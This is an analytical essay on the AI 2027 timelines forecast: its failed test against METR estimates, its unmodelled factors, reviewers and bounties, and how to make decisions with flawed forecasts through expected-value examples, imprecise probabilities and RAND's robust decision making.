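| None (2× now, 20× needed, doubling every 5 months) | 21 | May 2028 |
| 32× needed, the full model's median | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 15 | November 2027 |
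| 4× now, from a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.04× now, the low end of a METR study | 44 | April 2030 |

The authors prefer this method partly because the target is clearer than with time horizons. The table supports this, since raising the target from 20× to 32× adds less than four months. But much of the uncertainty has moved to the starting point, where figures from Anthropic's staff and from METR lead to dates more than two and a half years apart. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, while METR thought its own figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

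All three methods gave similar dates, which the authors called a "somewhat encouraging sign" of robustness. This was weak evidence, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and the methods differ only in how they set the capability an automated coder needs.

Less than three months later, the model failed a test. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used estimates by METR to calculate that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. METR's estimate was uncertain, but the authors accepted that their model had been wrong. They discussed possible reasons, including bad inputs and bad equations, without reaching a firm conclusion.

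They then kept only the runs that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those runs was February 2027, compared with July or September in a simpler extrapolation. Filtering is a reasonable way to use new evidence if the equations are right. If the equations caused the miss, the remaining runs are those whose unusual inputs offset the error, and the dates they give for later events may be wrong. The authors said they had published quickly and might have made errors, and asked readers for corrections.

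### What the sliders can't change

Users can change some of the model's form. They can choose whether time horizons grow exponentially, faster than exponentially or more slowly, and since August they have been able to pick one of the three methods from a menu. But they can't add a process that the developers left out. The model doesn't represent AI speeding up the design and production of chips, and it assumes that progress in training data keeps pace with progress in algorithms.

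Even the model's authors can't express all their views through its inputs. Brendan Halstead, who joined the forecasts in August 2026, thought the model made slow intelligence explosions too likely because it left out chip production. Changing the inputs, which is all the website's sliders allow, couldn't fix this, so Halstead altered the results afterwards. He gave each run a maximum length for the explosion, drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit. He also gave a quarter of runs a minimum of six months to allow for unknown delays.

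Until August, the model also let companies benefit from better algorithms without first training a new AI. Correcting this made very fast explosions less likely. Readers could not have found the omission by moving the sliders, and the authors say there may be others like it.

People also disagree about whether to plot time horizons against effective compute or calendar time. The model uses effective compute, so its trend slows if investment does. One commenter argued that a straight line against calendar time would predict better until shortly before the automated coder arrives, as it would have for computer chips. A second cited a 2013 comparison of 62 technologies by Béla Nagy and colleagues, in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either, so it would be worth publishing the results for both.

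Most visitors probably leave the sliders alone. The outside researcher found the number of inputs overwhelming and felt obliged to trust whoever had estimated them. A visitor who does the same sees only the authors' forecast and may feel that they have checked it. Ready-made settings from people who disagree with the forecast would help more than extra sliders. The AI 2027 forecast partly did this by showing FutureSearch's much later dates beside those of Lifland and Jurkovic. FutureSearch also published its reasons, including that real-world experiments can take weeks, months or years to give results.

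titotal, who had taken only a quick look at the new model, wanted something that neither sliders nor presets provide, an attempt to validate it against actual data. The failed test in November came from such a comparison.

### Reviewers and bounties

AI 2027 had far more reviewers than most forecasts. titotal's *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* notes that the team said hundreds of people, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, had reviewed the text, though some saw only parts of it. None of them reported that the early dates hardly depended on what AI could already do.

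Lifland later explained that the team sent the timelines write-up to everyone who received the later drafts of the scenario, but he thinks almost none of them looked at it. The team also asked a few people, chiefly forecasters at FutureSearch, to review the timelines specifically, but it mainly wanted them to estimate the inputs and didn't ask what they thought of the equations. Nobody raised the problems that titotal later found. Lifland estimates that the timelines model had received about 5% as much work as the scenario.

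Publishing the code doesn't guarantee that someone will find the model's faults. *The practical value of flawed models* describes an outsider's experiment with the AI 2027 simulation. The outsider found the superexponential curve suspicious, so they set its probability to about zero and carried on, without discovering how strangely the curve behaved. Switching off a doubtful assumption shows how much the result depends on it, but Johnson learned more by leaving it on and changing the starting horizon.

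The AI Futures Project pays bounties for finding mistakes, and gave Johnson and titotal $500 each. According to *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, it paid titotal for finding bugs and mistakes even though it rejected most of the critique. This is sensible, because critics can be paid without winning the whole argument. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) also promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Those prizes reward people for writing a different story rather than for finding errors in the model.

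Authors aren't good judges of how much an error matters until they rerun the model. Lifland first replied to titotal that the critique wouldn't move the group's median significantly. He later edited the reply to say it might, and fixing the interpolation bug did move the median significantly.

A bounty offered after publication also comes too late for readers who have already seen the headline. A forecaster could instead pay one or two people before publication to look for a defensible change to the inputs or equations that overturns the main claim. The forecaster should publish what each reviewer checked, because even a model with hundreds of reviewers may have had nobody run the code.

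## Acting on a forecast that fails the tests

titotal ended the critique of AI 2027 with advice. People were making life decisions on the strength of what titotal considered a shoddy model. They should look instead for plans that survive extreme uncertainty about AI, and stay away from gambles that would ruin them if their forecast proved wrong. titotal declined to offer a rival model, expecting any precise yearly forecast to make people overconfident.

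*Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* agrees about robust plans but disputes that weak models are useless. Lifland lists the alternatives: adjusting a model by intuition, estimating a number by intuition alone, thinking carefully without numbers, or not thinking about AI at all. He mostly does the first, and believes it works far better than his earlier approach, which was closer to pure intuition.

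There is little evidence on whether a model plus judgment forecasts better than judgment alone, and one case suggests it can do worse. Kokotajlo guessed 2027 before the AI 2027 model was built. In December 2025 he deferred to the group's new model and moved to later dates, but within a year he was back to 2027. If 2027 is right, following the model made his forecast worse for a while.

A commenter on titotal's critique argued that a bad model can be worse than none. The commenter cited Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and a paper on public debt that helped justify austerity in Europe before other researchers corrected a spreadsheet error in it. People gave these models more weight than they would have given an economist's hunch, and they could make the same mistake with AI 2027.

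The authors compare their scenario to wargames about Taiwan, which help armed forces prepare even though nobody can predict how the war would go. The comparison is good, but it supports using a forecast only to find out where plans fail. Officers don't run wargames to learn when a war will start.

### The law-school choice

Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school. They might think there is a 10% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, will arrive while they study. They would regret going if it did, but 10% seems low enough to take the risk. If they refuse to give a number, they might ignore AGI because it is speculative, which means acting as if it were far away. Or they might avoid all costly commitments because the future is uncertain, which means acting as if AGI could be close.

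Suppose that law school costs $300,000 in fees and lost wages, and that a normal legal career leaves the student better off by an amount G after paying for it. If p is the chance that AGI arrives before graduation and makes the degree worthless, then

expected gain = (1 − p) × G − p × $300,000

The choice flips where this is zero, at p = G ÷ (G + $300,000).

| Gain from a normal career, G | Choice flips at | If p is 10% | If p is 30% | If p is 55% |
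|---|---|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | 67% | Go | Go | Go |
| $200,000 | 40% | Go | Go | Don't go |
| $100,000 | 25% | Go | Don't go | Don't go |

The last two columns use the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from the corrected AI 2027 model (30%) and the original (55%). A superhuman coder isn't AGI, but the figures show how much the corrections could matter. The corrections reverse the second student's decision but don't change the first's or the third's. Whether a model is good enough to act on therefore depends partly on how close the choice is.

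The table also limits what Lifland's argument can show. As he says, a student who enrols without estimating anything has taken a position on AGI, but that position can be very vague. The first student, for example, is committed only to the view that the chance is below 67%.

His version of the example counts any arrival after graduation as harmless, which is too generous. If the first student's degree adds $30,000 a year for 30 years, it takes ten years of work to recover the cost. Suppose there is a 10% chance of AGI during law school and a further 30% chance in the ten years after it, spread evenly. An arrival in those ten years costs the student $150,000 on average, so the expected gain in thousands of dollars is

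0.6 × 600 − 0.3 × 150 − 0.1 × 300 = 285

compared with 510 when only the three years of study count. The student should still go, but needs a forecast for the next 13 years.

Lifland also finds titotal's advice hard to follow without probabilities, because "extreme uncertainty" can mean very different things. If AGI is equally likely in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance of it arriving during law school is 0.3%, and all three students should enrol. Someone else might take extreme uncertainty to mean giving some weight to the views of AI company leaders, many of whom expect AGI soon. That could make the chance a hundred times higher, in which case the third student should not enrol.

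### Giving a range instead of a number

Anthony DiGiovanni was the commenter who advised forecasters torn between 40 and 50 to report the whole range. *Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) gives the full case for such ranges, known as imprecise probabilities. When the evidence doesn't favour one number over another, picking one is arbitrary, and a forecaster can decline to pick.

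An imprecise forecast is different from a wide one. In the small doubling model, a forecaster might be unable to choose between median doubling times of four and five months. Suppose eight draws in ten fall within a factor of 1.5 of the median, and the target stays at 9.4 doublings. The chance that AI reaches a one-month horizon by the end of 2027 is 34% with a median of four months and 13% with a median of five. A conventional forecaster would settle on 4.5 months and report 22%, while DiGiovanni would report the whole range from 13% to 34%.

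To make decisions with a range of probabilities, DiGiovanni starts from maximality, the rule that you should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability in the range. If the three students all put the chance of AGI before graduation at 13% to 34%, the first two should go, because their choices flip at 67% and 40%, both above the range. The third student's choice flips at 25%, inside the range, so the rule permits either option.

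A range of chances can permit either option without making the third student indifferent between them. If the student thought the chance was exactly 25%, a $5,000 scholarship would be enough to make law school the better choice. With a range, the scholarship isn't enough to decide between the options, because law school still loses $31,000 on average at 34% and gains $53,000 at 13%.

Another participant in the thread objected that this argument would stop people from giving a median for any unprecedented event, even though forecasters have done reasonably well on increasingly unusual questions. DiGiovanni answered that this record shows people can be somewhat precise in some fields, but not how precise they can be about AGI, where they get little feedback on their guesses.

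### When the range leaves a choice open

A rule that permits both options can also permit foolish combinations of them. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, shows this with two bets on a single claim, such as that AI reaches a one-month horizon by the end of 2027. Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain, yet the rule can permit someone to refuse both.

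Bet A is worth taking if the claim is less than 60% likely to be true, and bet B if it is more than 40% likely. For someone whose range is 10% to 80%, both bets are optional. They may turn down A and then B a moment later, and so give up the $5 that taking both would guarantee. Elga concludes that a perfectly rational person would never have such a range.

One way out is to bet according to the middle of the range, in this case 45%. A ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true is then worth exactly $45 to the bettor. Elga argues that if the evidence is too thin to support a probability of exactly 45%, it is also too thin to support a price of exactly $45.

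DiGiovanni answers the complaint that ranges leave choices undecided by arguing that people can decide them for other reasons, such as their obligations to others. The third student might go to law school to keep a promise to a parent. DiGiovanni accepts that the ends of a range are also somewhat arbitrary, but considers them less arbitrary than a single number.

The reply helps the student but doesn't resolve the problem of the two bets, because refusing both is a mistake whatever other reasons someone has. The practical remedy is to consider related choices together. Someone could turn down law school because AGI may come soon, then turn down a job in AI safety because AGI may come late, and end up with neither career. Each refusal is defensible within the range, but someone who compared the pairs of choices would probably not refuse both.

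### Testing the plan instead of the forecast

A third approach puts off the argument about probabilities. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) explains robust decision making, a RAND method that Lempert and Popper describe as a way to make decisions with many "highly imperfect forecasts". Analysts start with a plan and run a model on hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, whereas they would usually agree on a best forecast first and then choose a plan to suit it. They then look for the conditions that separate the runs where the plan works from those where it fails, and use them to improve the plan. The search resembles Monte Carlo filtering, with the plan's success as the true-or-false claim.

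RAND tried this with a water agency in Southern California whose 2005 plan left out climate change. The analysts ran the plan through 200 cases and counted it as failing if it cost at least 20% more than the agency's best estimate. It failed in 120. Three of the six uncertain factors explained the failures, but only in combination: at least 10% less rain, at least 3% less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger than expected effect of climate change on imported water.

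The agency didn't have to decide how likely that combination was. Failures fell to about 30 if it kept the same early investments but checked supply against demand every five years and acted when the gap grew too large. The agency chose a version with some extra recycling and storage, which failed in 25. Lempert and colleagues report that the plan won support even from ratepayers who doubted climate change.

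The US Congress wanted to know whether federal terrorism insurance would save taxpayers money. RAND varied 17 inputs and found that two mattered most: the likelihood of a very large attack and how much Congress would pay uninsured owners afterwards. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had fixed that payment at zero and concluded that the insurance would cost taxpayers money, but almost any other value would have reversed their conclusion.

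### A lease tested on nine forecasts

The same method works on a small scale. Suppose that in March 2025 a programming school needs classrooms for up to five years, and that its students will stop coming once AI reaches a one-month time horizon. It can sign a five-year lease at $100,000 a year, rent one year at a time at $130,000, or sign a five-year lease at $110,000 a year with the right to leave after three years.

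The forecasts are the nine versions of the small doubling model with an 80% success rate, one for each combination of three starting years for the trend and three forms of curve. The table gives the total rent in thousands of dollars.

| Years the school needs the rooms | Versions | Five-year lease | Yearly rent | Lease with exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 500 | 260 | 330 |
| 3 | 2 | 500 | 390 | 330 |
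| 4 | 3 | 500 | 520 | 550 |
| 5 | 3 | 500 | 650 | 550 |

An option fails here if it costs over $100,000 more than the cheapest option in the same row. The plain lease fails in three of the nine versions. In two of them, doublings start at the pace since 2024 and either stay at that pace or get faster. In the third, they start at the pace since 2023 and get faster. Yearly rent fails in the three slowest versions. The lease with an exit never fails, although it is the cheapest in only two versions.

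Compared with the plain lease, the exit costs an extra $50,000 if the school needs the rooms for more than three years and saves $170,000 if it doesn't. The exit is worth having if the chance of leaving within three years is above 23% (50 ÷ 220). Someone who puts that chance at 30% and someone who puts it at 55% disagree strongly about AI, but both should choose the lease with the exit.

The result still depends on which forecasts the school includes. If students stopped coming within a year, which is faster than in any of the nine versions, the lease with an exit would cost $200,000 more than yearly rent and would fail. The $100,000 limit is also a judgment, and with a limit of $60,000 the lease with an exit would fail in the fastest version. Robust decision making therefore requires as much care in choosing ranges and forms as a sensitivity analysis does.

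### When no plan suits every date

Some choices have no equivalent of the exit clause. Someone who works on AI governance argued, in a reply to titotal on the EA Forum, that the best plans for early and late AGI can be so different that a compromise would do badly either way. A person who expects AGI in a few years might go straight into state politics, while one who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade building expertise. When people have to choose one plan, even rough evidence about dates is useful, so a flawed model may be worth consulting.

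The reply also pointed out that most people were doing nothing, which is a bet too. It defended several things people had done after reading forecasts like AI 2027, such as saving less or putting off having children, as reasonable hedges that would do no irreversible harm if AGI came late. That seems to understate the risk of putting off having children, since people who wait several years can't always have them later. titotal's warning about gambles that go badly wrong applies here, and people can follow it without a forecast by asking what they would lose if AGI came 20 years later than they expected.

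Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, applies a similar test in both directions. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027, or if it assumes the crucial events happen in 2027 and has no fallback if they take longer. He says he has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if somebody builds it in 2027. Robust decision making treats a condition under which every plan fails as a reason to try to prevent that condition, and Mowshowitz likewise concludes that people need more time.

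### A failed model is not evidence for a late date

A worthless model is no evidence either way, so discrediting a forecast of early AGI doesn't show that AGI will come late. Suppose someone put the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at 20%, then read AI 2027 and raised it to 40%. If they later decide that the model is worthless, they should go back to 20%. Going down to 5% would treat a mistake in the calculation as evidence about AI. Corrections to a model, however, can be evidence for a later date, as AI 2027's were.

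Scott Alexander described a more general version of this mistake in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. People reason that since nobody can predict what will happen, everything will be fine. He wrote that people had long reasoned this way about AI timelines, but that when nobody has any idea when something will happen, it sometimes happens soon.

Press coverage of the AI Futures Project's later forecasts came close to this. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that the group's 2027 prediction now seemed too optimistic and that superintelligence might emerge closer to 2034. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said that several other articles about the change, including one in the Guardian, contained substantial errors. Readers who took the revision as a promise of extra years had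 evidence against that reading within a year. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated a speed-up in AI research that was five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

Models can also forecast too late a date, as Biological Anchors did. Kokotajlo recalls an analysis by Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI, whose median estimate of the computing power needed to run transformative AI was eight to ten orders of magnitude above GPT-4's. Kokotajlo thought this was far too high. Most people who expect AGI late have no model for anyone to check. Zvi thought few claims in the debate would survive scrutiny like titotal's, because the critic would soon find that somebody had made up the numbers.
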